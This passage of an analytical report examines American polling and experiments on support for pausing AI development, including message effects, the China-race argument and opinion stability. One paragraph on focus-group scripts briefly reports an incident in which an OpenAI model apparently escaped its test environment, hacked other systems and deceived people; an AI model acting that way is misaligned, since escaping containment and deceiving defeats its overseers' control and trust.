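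A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides a better measurement, but of beliefs about risk rather than support for a pause. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event.

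The average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 chose the same range. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

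This audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker whose persuasiveness was being measured was one of the researchers. Even so, the pattern fits the averaging model of judgment, in which a new argument counts for less when a person already has many thoughts on the subject. It also suggests that the April 2023 results may be out of date, since more Americans have now heard the case for a pause and the same news items would probably move them less.

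### Experiments with a control group

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the shortest messages. In March 2020, 1,936 adults from a probability panel received a definition of AI. One group then read a hopeful sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems. A second group read a one-sentence warning, which ended by saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither.

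Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, for funding AI research with public money and for "banning artificial intelligence altogether". Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers on the ban and averaged all three into one score from 0 to 4. This is the only one of the four experiments that asked about anything like a ban, but that question made up a third of the score, and a total ban is far broader than a pause on advanced systems.

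Average support was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the warning. Neither message group differed clearly from the control group, although the two differed from each other. Pictures made little difference alone but seemed to strengthen a sentence that matched them. Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the warning with pictures of menacing film robots to 2.70 among those who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of the Siri and Alexa assistants.

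Whole articles had larger effects in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, the researchers showed people from an opt-in panel one of two mock news articles, each a little over 400 words long. Both covered health care, jobs, public safety and education, with one presenting hopes about AI and the other worries. The control group read only a definition of AI.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the worried article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67, and the hopeful one raised it by 0.24. The worried article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21, while the hopeful article had no clear effect on it. The worried article also increased agreement, by 0.31, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications". Of these outcomes, that statement is the closest to a conditional pause,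 but it applies to releasing AI, not developing it.

These shifts can be converted roughly into percentages of people. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7 (an assumption, but plausible for a seven-point scale), a shift of 0.21 points moves at most 5% of people across any given line, such as the one between neutral and favorable. A shift of 0.67 points moves at most about 16%.

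The experiment had a flaw that may have affected all of these results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which excluded the least patient people from the two article groups but not from the control group, which had no article to read. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the hopeful article and 877 who read the worried one. The difference in patience could explain part of the gap between readers and nonreaders, but comparing the two articles largely avoids the problem.

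Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on a narrower subject, AI's environmental effects, with 2,142 Americans from Prolific. One message explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist and half from a news article, but the stated source made almost no difference.

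People rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The warning lowered the rating by 29 points and the hopeful message raised it by 21. The messages had less effect on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on the same scale. The warning raised support by 5.4 points and the hopeful message lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. By the usual two-sided standard, neither effect on support for regulation is clearly different from zero.

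The warning changed beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed support for a policy based on those beliefs. People already leaned toward regulation, which left less room for support to grow, and learning that AI uses a lot of electricity doesn't settle what the government should do about it. The hopeful message did raise support for one policy, government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, by 15 points, probably because the message was about saving energy in buildings. To change many people's views on a policy, a message may need to be about the policy itself and not only the problem.

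The largest of the four experiments used speeches by a fictitious politician. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024, including 3,979 Americans. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic speech, predicted job losses and worse working conditions in a pessimistic one, and combined the two in a balanced one. Respondents then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

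In the control group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 points, the balanced speech raised it by 4.0 and the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The effects did not clearly differ between countries. "Intervene" is vague, however, and could include helping the industry. The balanced speech also increased support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.6 points.

| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Effect of hopeful message | Effect of warning |
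|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for AI, scored 0 to 4 | +0.09 (not clear) | −0.09 (not clear) |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | About 400 words | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph on energy | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies, −100 to 100 | −4.2 (not clear) | +5.4 (borderline) |
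| Battiston and colleagues | Three-paragraph speech | Share who want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |

None of the warnings changed policy views by nearly as much as the 15-point rise from April 2023. One reason might be that the earlier study had no control group. Another is that some of its news items argued for the policy in the question, while the speeches and articles in these experiments described AI's effects in general. A pause was also a newer idea than regulation, so people may have had less fixed opinions about it.

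Warnings usually had more effect than hopeful messages, but this may not give supporters of a pause an advantage, because opponents don't have to praise AI. They can say that a pause would be impossible to enforce or would help China, and none of these four experiments tested those arguments. A warning can also make people want more regulation without making them want a halt. Many voters prefer safety standards to a ban, and a frightening article could leave them even more committed to standards.

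### Which arguments persuade people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared how compelling people found different messages, without measuring opinion before or after. The study was done for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public in reducing AI risks. In October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times in all.

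Messages about jobs and children scored best, while those about human extinction scored worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble relating to dangers outside their own experience.

The test ranks messages but doesn't show how many people each would persuade. A message that always came last could still be persuasive, and the top message might change few opinions because people already agreed with it. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for a pause by 1 point because nearly everyone has already heard it, while a message about extinction raises support by 5 points because it is new. Respondents could still call the jobs message more compelling. A message can also be compelling without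 being relevant to a pause. Someone worried about children using chatbots might ask for age limits, which wouldn't stop any lab from training a more powerful model.

The best recent evidence on how people of different politics respond to the arguments is qualitative. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The firm doesn't report how many people took part.

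In the July script, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real case had made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had dismissed them as speculation in July.

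This result suggests that wordings like YouGov's, which relied on the authority of "technology leaders", may do little to persuade conservatives, even if they persuade some liberals. The result also qualifies the finding by Brodeur and colleagues that the messenger hardly matters. They compared a scientist with a journalist on energy use, while the executives in the July script were warning about their own products.

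Besides switching from executives to the incident, the August script acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The new claim also helped, slightly more with liberals than with conservatives. Different people may have taken part in the two rounds, and public concern about AI may have changed in between. So the tests are a good source of ideas about what persuades people, but they can't show how much each change contributed.

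Conservatives reluctantly accepted government regulation after hearing about the risks, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. The measures included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but not a pause. In the July round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so their support was not evidence that the warnings had worked.

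Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid progress, and it did badly. Participants doubted its claims about longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and they did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem. Engagious itself says that the script contained many weak arguments, so the result is limited evidence that optimism about AI is hard to sell in 2026, and a poor test of what a well-funded campaign against a pause could achieve. Such a campaign could drop those promises and talk about jobs at local data centers instead.

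### When people hear both sides

In a real debate, people who hear the case for a pause will often hear the case against it too. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this situation, which they call competitive framing. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes some considerations over others. Bingaman and colleagues summarize the research as showing that a one-sided message can move opinion in its direction, but hearing both sides can cancel the effect and bring people back toward the middle. They also cite other researchers whose work casts some doubt on this.

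The averaging model explains why arguments for and against may not fully cancel when one is stronger. In the earlier example, a strong pro-pause argument worth +5 moved someone with a single lukewarm thought, worth +1, to +3. If an equally strong opposing argument follows, the average falls to about +0.3, close to the starting point. But if the opposing argument is weak, worth only −1, the average falls to about +1.7, which is still more favorable to a pause than the starting point.

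Under the same model, a weak pro-pause argument can reduce the support that a strong one has just gained, so campaigners may do worse by using every argument they have. If they follow the +5 argument with a pro-pause argument worth +2, the average drops from +3 to about +2.7.

The balanced speech that Battiston and colleagues tested is the best AI example of competing messages. If its optimistic and pessimistic halves had counted equally, the effect would have been about +2 points, halfway between −2.6 and +6.7. It was +4.0, which could mean that people gave the pessimistic half more weight, but the difference is small enough to be chance. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sentences scored 2.55, between the 2.59 and 2.41 of the groups that read only one, but the effects were too small to show whether the sentences canceled each other out.

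Hearing both sides made people less willing to sign a petition on AI, even though it made more of them want politicians to intervene. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents three petitions, and 45% of the control group was willing to sign one. The balanced speech lowered willingness by 3.5 percentage points and the optimistic speech by 3.0, while the pessimistic speech had no clear effect. Only about 3% of all respondents went on to sign a petition.

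In a University of Maryland survey, people considered both sides in much greater detail. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered a proposal to require testing of AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The 1,202 respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order. According to CISSM's summary, 77–84% found the arguments for such rules convincing, and 59–69% found the arguments against them convincing. In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

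Many people evidently found arguments on both sides convincing. The most successful opposing argument, which 69% of respondents found convincing, was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power over AI. Since 79% favored the proposal, at least 48% must have favored it and also found this argument convincing. Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet were slightly more likely to favor the proposal (84% compared with 81%). A pollster therefore can't predict support for a pause from the share of people who find an argument against it convincing.

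Everyone in the survey read all the arguments, so nobody knows what support would have been without them. It might also have been 79%. Respondents also read an introduction that compared testing AI to testing new drugs, which probably raised support for the proposal. A popular safety rule can keep a large majority after people have considered several objections, but a testing rule is milder than a pause. The objection that caution would slow innovation should be more persuasive against a policy meant to stop development.

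### Why a campaign would have a smaller effect

Most of these researchers asked for opinions within minutes of showing the message. Battiston and colleagues also surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. They found no remaining differences between the groups, either on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy.

Some of the effect may have remained. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5 points. The pessimistic speech had originally raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, so an effect half that size could have gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys and may have drawn people's attention away from AI. But the result doesn't support the idea that a single message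 has a lasting effect.

Surveys also make people pay attention. Battiston and colleagues did not let anyone continue until they had correctly answered questions about the speech, and only 59% did so without a mistake. A voter who sees the same speech online can scroll past it. If a pro-pause article raises support by 15 points among those who read it, and a fifth of voters do, support among all voters rises by 3 points. If only a third of that effect is left by election day, the gain is 1 point, not counting the effect of any replies from opponents.

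A campaign has an advantage over a survey because it can repeat its message for months. Repetition might make an effect last, or people might get tired of it, but none of the experiments above tested this. Events can also help a campaign. Engagious found that the Hugging Face incident was more persuasive than warnings from executives, and an incident like that can reach people who would never read an article about AI policy. However, most of the participants first heard of it from the focus group's script.

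## How much does the argument about China reduce support?

American politicians who oppose slowing AI down often argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) names Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who make the same argument against regulation.

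In a May 2024 poll, the share of voters who wanted limits on AI development fell from 66% to 50% after they considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI. This is the clearest measurement of the argument's effect, but limits can be much milder than a pause, and the poll had no control group.

### The argument and the reply

The argument is that if the United States halts advanced AI development, China will carry on, because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and will overtake the United States. According to this argument, a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans than the dangers that led people to propose a pause.

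Supporters of a pause usually reply that China could pause too. The 2023 open letter, for example, called for a pause that included every key actor. Supporters also say that a lead in unsafe systems has little value, because a system that nobody can control endangers the country that builds it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) develops the second reply with a model of countries acting in their own interest. In the model, a moratorium becomes the better strategy for a country once losing control of AI would be bad enough relative to the other stakes.

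A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why both sides can have a point. Suppose that leading in AI is worth 100 to the United States, a Chinese lead is worth -50, and a joint halt is worth 0. If both countries continue, each has an even chance of taking the lead. If at least one continues, there is a 10% chance that humans lose control, which is worth -C to the United States. The expected results for the United States are as follows.

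| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 0 | −50 − 0.1C |
| United States continues | 100 − 0.1C | 25 − 0.1C |

If C is 500, the United States does better by continuing, whatever China does. If C is 2,000, it does better by halting when China halts (0 instead of −100), but it should still continue when China continues (−175 instead of −250). Greater danger therefore makes a joint pause attractive, but not a lone American one. This assumes that a lone halt doesn't reduce the danger. If it did, for instance because the remaining developers felt less pressure to cut corners, halting alone could make sense too.

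People who take the danger of AI seriously may still disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether China would join one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the roughly 60% support for the six-month pause in 2023 as a sign that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met. That support is weak evidence, because YouGov's questions about the pause did not mention competition with China.

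### The same question before and after

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) describes an online poll of 2,000 registered voters from May 11 to 14, 2024. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran it with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or that "put limits on its development".

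The pollster then told voters that a slowdown in the United States might let China and its ruling Communist Party take the lead in AI, and asked whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China taking the lead was the greater worry for 43% of voters, and rapid development at home was for 36%. When asked about international agreements to limit AI, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. The pollster then repeated the first question.

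| Preferred policy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Put limits on development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% | +2 |

More respondents still favored limits, but the lead shrank from 47 points to 17. America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development remained a minority position.

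The project's report says that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but that figure is only the net movement. Support for limits fell by 16 points, so at least 16% of voters must have changed their answer, and more did if some moved in the opposite direction.

Chance can't explain a shift this large. When the same people answer twice, the margin of error depends on how many change their answer. If 18% had switched to rapid development and 4% away from it, the margin on the 14-point rise would be about 2 points before weighting, compared with nearly 4 points for two separate groups of 1,000.

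But the argument may not have caused the whole shift. As in the 2023 study of news items about a pause, some respondents may have guessed why the pollster was repeating a question and answered accordingly. The middle questions also gave only one side. None mentioned that a lead in unsafe systems might be worthless, and the question about trust drew attention to the main weakness of an international agreement.

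Differences between age groups suggest that the argument had some effect. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters and from 16% to 36% in Generation X, but only from 34% to 35% in Generation Z. Young voters were also the least likely to consider China's leadership the greater risk (23%, compared with 49% of the oldest group). If repeating the question had caused the shift, the youngest voters should have moved too. The sample had only about 300 people under 30, so their true shift could have been several points larger or smaller.

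Support for speed rose by similar amounts in both parties, 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Democrats had started out slightly more supportive.

At least 10% of voters (43 − 33) accepted the argument that China's leadership was the greater risk but did not then choose development "as quickly as possible". They may have thought that the United States could limit AI and stay ahead, or found that option too extreme.

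### Choosing between safety and the lead

Most pollsters who have asked about this trade-off made people choose between safety rules and keeping a lead over China. The results show which option people prefer after reading about China, but not how many people the argument persuaded, because nobody answers a version without it. If 60% choose safety rules, the argument may have reduced support for them by 30 points or not at all.

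| Poll | Cautious option | Rival option | Cautious | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
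| Public First, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 35% | 43% |

Support for the cautious option ranged from 35% to 80%. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes the Gallup poll, a useful starting point because neither of its two options named a rival country. Choosing safety meant accepting slower development, and few people minded that.

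The Fox News question mentioned China only as a reason to develop AI quickly. The wording Balara reports gives no downside to the careful approach, so respondents could assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Among respondents with a view, 80% chose the cautious side in the Fox News poll and 90% did in Gallup's (80 of 89 percentage points). Mentioning China might explain part of that difference, but so might the choice to poll registered voters or almost any other difference in wording.

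In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,040 Americans, TIME reported in 2024, the cautious option had the United States use its lead to prevent other countries from building powerful AI, by enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". A respondent who wanted both safety and an advantage over China could therefore choose it. In another question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing to be first. The pollster described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which should appeal to people worried about China.

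These results are more than two years old and provide little evidence about support for a halt. At the time, the institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that voters wanted something between a halt and free rein for industry.

Only Public First, a polling company, found more support for keeping the lead than for caution. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) note in *What does the public think about AI?* that the disagreement cut across demographic groups and parties. Public First's question gave caution a drawback by pairing responsible development with the prospect of China taking the lead. It also made the other option sound mild, since staying at the frontier doesn't require anyone to drop safety rules or develop AI "as quickly as possible".

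Public First and America's New Majority Project ran their polls in the same month but got opposite results. Public First's respondents preferred the frontier option by 8 points, while America's New Majority Project's voters preferred limits by 17, even after the questions about China. Public First's poll covered adults and the other covered registered voters, but that is unlikely to produce a 25-point difference, so the wording of the options is a better explanation.

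### Why the wording can reverse the result

Many Americans want both safety rules and an American lead in AI. In the Gallup poll, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59% must have held both views (79 + 80 − 100).

Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 always choose safety, 25 always choose keeping the US lead in AI, and 45 want both. If the cautious option lets the United States keep its lead, as the AI Policy Institute's did, the 45 can choose it without giving anything up, and it wins 75 to 25. If the other option is to stay at the frontier, with no mention of weaker rules, the 45 may reasonably assume it includes safety. If they choose it, the cautious option loses 70 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind about either goal.

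The phrase "keeping the lead" therefore raises support for whichever option contains it. "Falling behind" lowers support for the option said to cause it, and may lower it more if the pollster presents the loss as certain instead of possible. "Safety rules" raises support for the cautious option because the phrase includes a benefit, whereas "limits on development" includes only a restriction. A pollster who describes the cautious option as safety rules with only a delay, and the rival option as having fewer rules, should expect a large majority for caution.

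Swartz describes two polls in which majorities of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the rules might weaken the country's competitive position. From April 3 to 7, 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead. Most preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Among 2,299 registered voters surveyed from March 23 to 28, 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

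Swartz calls each result a majority and refers readers to the firm's data portal for the full tables. A majority could be 51% or 75%, so these results can't show whether support changed between the two years. They do show that a majority can choose a cautious option even when the United States might lose its lead as a result, which makes Public First's 2024 result a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Growing worry about AI or the word "potentially" could explain the difference.

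Naming China may reduce Republican support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. In 2025, when the stated cost of stricter rules was global competitiveness, most voters in each party preferred them. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. If Republican support did fall, Trump's opposition to regulation is another possible cause.

### How much do Americans value leading in AI?

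The argument about China should work best on people who care whether the United States leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a question that mentioned no trade-off, 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all.

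RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports figures similar to Pew's, though it sounds more emphatic. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher, close to the 77% in Pew's poll who considered it at least somewhat important. About 44% rated it 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%. How strongly Americans seem to care about leading depends largely on which cutoff the analyst chooses.

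More Americans give high importance to AI safety than to competing with China. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders). So at least 3 in 10 gave high importance to human control but not to the competition. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. A ranking like this doesn't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

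Older people and Republicans care most about US leadership in AI. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered it highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30. That fits the 2024 poll, in which older voters' views shifted most. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans considered it highly important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Labow reports that the parties also differ on competing with other countries in the AP-NORC poll.

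A question about "losing the lead" is based on the premise that the United States is ahead in AI, which few Americans believe. In Pew's poll, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% thought China was and a third were unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might see a pause as giving up the race for good, or might decide that the race is a poor reason to take risks.

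RAND also found that people who knew more about AI valued US leadership more but were no more worried about China leading. RAND attributes this worry to broader views of China rather than fears about AI. If so, the argument's effect on support could change with US-China relations, even if opinions of AI stayed the same.

### Does the argument work against a pause?

These polls tested the argument about China against limits, safety rules, stricter regulation or responsible development, all of which would let American companies keep building more powerful systems. None tested it against a pause, where the argument should be stronger because a rival can catch up faster with a country that has stopped.

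In the 2024 poll, limits lost about a quarter of their supporters (16 out of 66). In 2025, 67% supported a pause in a Verasight question that named no rival country. If the argument about China reduced that support by the same proportion, roughly 51% would remain. This is a rough estimate. The real loss could be larger because a halt gives China more of an opening, or smaller because Americans have become more worried about AI since 2024 and would normally also hear a reply to the argument.

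Support might also fall less if the pause were international. In its 2023 introduction, YouGov said that the letter's signers wanted a worldwide pause, so respondents who read it had some reason to assume that China would stop too. An international ban can be popular. CISSM found that a bipartisan majority favored a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. But distrust of China could weaken support for a joint pause, since most voters in the 2024 poll had no trust in its government to comply.

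*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a randomized experiment on competition with China. Most of its messages about a US-China arms race did little to change Americans' preferences, but one caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment came well before the public debate about a pause, but it suggests that mentioning an arms race does not always make people want to race.

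To test the argument directly, a pollster could randomly assign people to three versions of a question about a pause. The first would leave China out, the second would say that China was expected to continue developing AI, and the third would say that China had agreed to halt and that inspectors could verify this. About 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, before accounting for weighting. The gap between the first two versions would measure how much the argument reduces support for a pause, and the gap between the last two would measure how much support an agreement could restore. The pollster should also ask whether respondents believe that China would keep its word, because those who don't may answer the third version as if it were the second.

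## How firm are these opinions, and does it matter who was asked and who paid?

An argument about China can change many people's minds only if their opinions on AI are not firm. The most direct way to test how firm they are would be to ask the same people about a pause twice, several months apart, but none of the main pause polls did this. Research on other subjects gives some idea of what the results might be.

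### Answers made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, that many survey answers don't express an opinion. Interviewers had asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had changed their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, but they matched both about equally well. Converse concluded that less than a fifth of the sample had a fixed opinion, and that the others picked an answer more or less at random each time.

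People will even give opinions on things that don't exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and roughly a third took a position on it. Rethink Priorities warned that its 2023 questions about AI might be collecting similar "pseudo-opinions", because the subject was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

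Random answers would not necessarily make a pause look more popular than it is. In the version of YouGov's April 2023 question that cited nobody, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed one. If people without an opinion split evenly between the two, they added equally to both and did not change the net support of 35 points. At most, they made up all of the opposition and an equal 22 points of the support, so at least 35% of respondents were real supporters.

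But guesses may not split evenly, because a pause sounds like the safe answer to someone who has just read about human extinction. If guessers preferred a pause three to one, 57 guesses in favor would come with 19 against, and YouGov's totals could come from a public with no real supporters. That is very unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

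John Zaller gave a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have several, often conflicting, thoughts about an issue, which he called considerations. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever few come to mind. Their answers can therefore change between interviews even when their considerations stay the same.

Suppose someone has ten thoughts about pausing AI, six in favor and four against, and answers according to the majority of whichever three come to mind. This person supports a pause two times out of three. Although the person leans toward a pause, the chance of giving the same answer in two separate interviews is only 56% (5/9), compared with 50% for someone answering at random.

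Suppose the question supplies one of the three thoughts. The chance of support rises to 87% if it mentions "profound risks" and drops to 33% if it mentions losing to China, even though the person has learned nothing new in either case. Wording changed real respondents' answers much less in YouGov's 2023 experiment, perhaps because many of them had thoughts that mostly favored one side, or because they had already been thinking about AI and extinction.

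On Converse's account, a poll mostly measures noise plus whatever cue the question gives. Zaller's account implies that poll totals contain information about the balance of thoughts in the public, although no single wording gives the "true" level of support. Zaller's account fits the pause polls better, because support changes a great deal with the alternatives offered but does so in ways that make sense. For example, voters prefer a ban to no regulation, and safety standards to a ban.

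Zaller also thought that people pick up many of their considerations from politicians they trust, but neither party has much of this trust on AI. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. If party leaders took clear and opposite positions on a pause, opinion could become firmer and more partisan.

### How stable are opinions about AI?

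The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer 2026. It calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, which is 1 if the answers line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Question | Correlation between the two interviews |
|---|---|
| How often the person uses AI | 0.66 |
| Expected effect of AI on the United States | 0.64 |
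| How much the person has heard about AI | 0.56 |
| New data centers in the person's area | 0.55 |

In the simplest version of Converse's model, the correlation equals the share of people with a fixed opinion. That would mean a little over half of respondents had a fixed opinion on data centers and almost two thirds had one on AI's effects. But real changes of mind also lower the correlation, and opposition to data centers rose by about 12 points between the interviews, so these shares are probably too low.

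People's opinions about AI's effects were nearly as stable as their reports of how often they use it. People don't make up their AI use on the spot, although some did change their habits over those months, so this comparison is a good argument against the idea that most AI opinions are empty. It slightly overstates how stable the opinions are, because the 0.64 covers only 1,089 people, presumably those who gave a substantive answer both times.

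A pause is a harder subject than AI's overall effects. In the summer interviews, 24% of adults had heard only a little or nothing about AI, and most people who have heard about AI have probably heard much less about proposals to halt it. When the center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, a third weren't sure. But only 1% weren't sure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. People seem to have a general feeling that there should be more regulation, but much less idea of what it should look like. Support for a pause may often come from the same feeling.

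(Critics of Converse, starting with Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed vague questions for much of the instability. On that view, someone with a perfectly steady opinion could still answer differently each time because "some kinds of AI development" brings a different kind to mind.)

### Worry and importance

In April 2023, the same month that YouGov found 69% support for a pause, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

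Worry has grown since then. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, 37% worried "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all", or 56% in total. Nearly all of the change had happened by summer 2024. A randomly chosen adult in early 2025 had about a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, but only a 51% chance compared with one from summer 2024 (50% would mean no difference).

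Other polls find far more concern. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac question in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't show how many Americans regularly worry about extinction because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, people can read a question about "concern" as asking how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who never thinks about AI can honestly say that its possible threat to human survival is concerning.

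How much voters appear to care about AI at election time also depends on the question. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026 let people name several important issues. In that survey, 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Far fewer people chose AI when they had to pick a single issue. Lange (2026), in *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports that 48% of registered voters picked the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for AI and all other issues combined. In the AP's election survey, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

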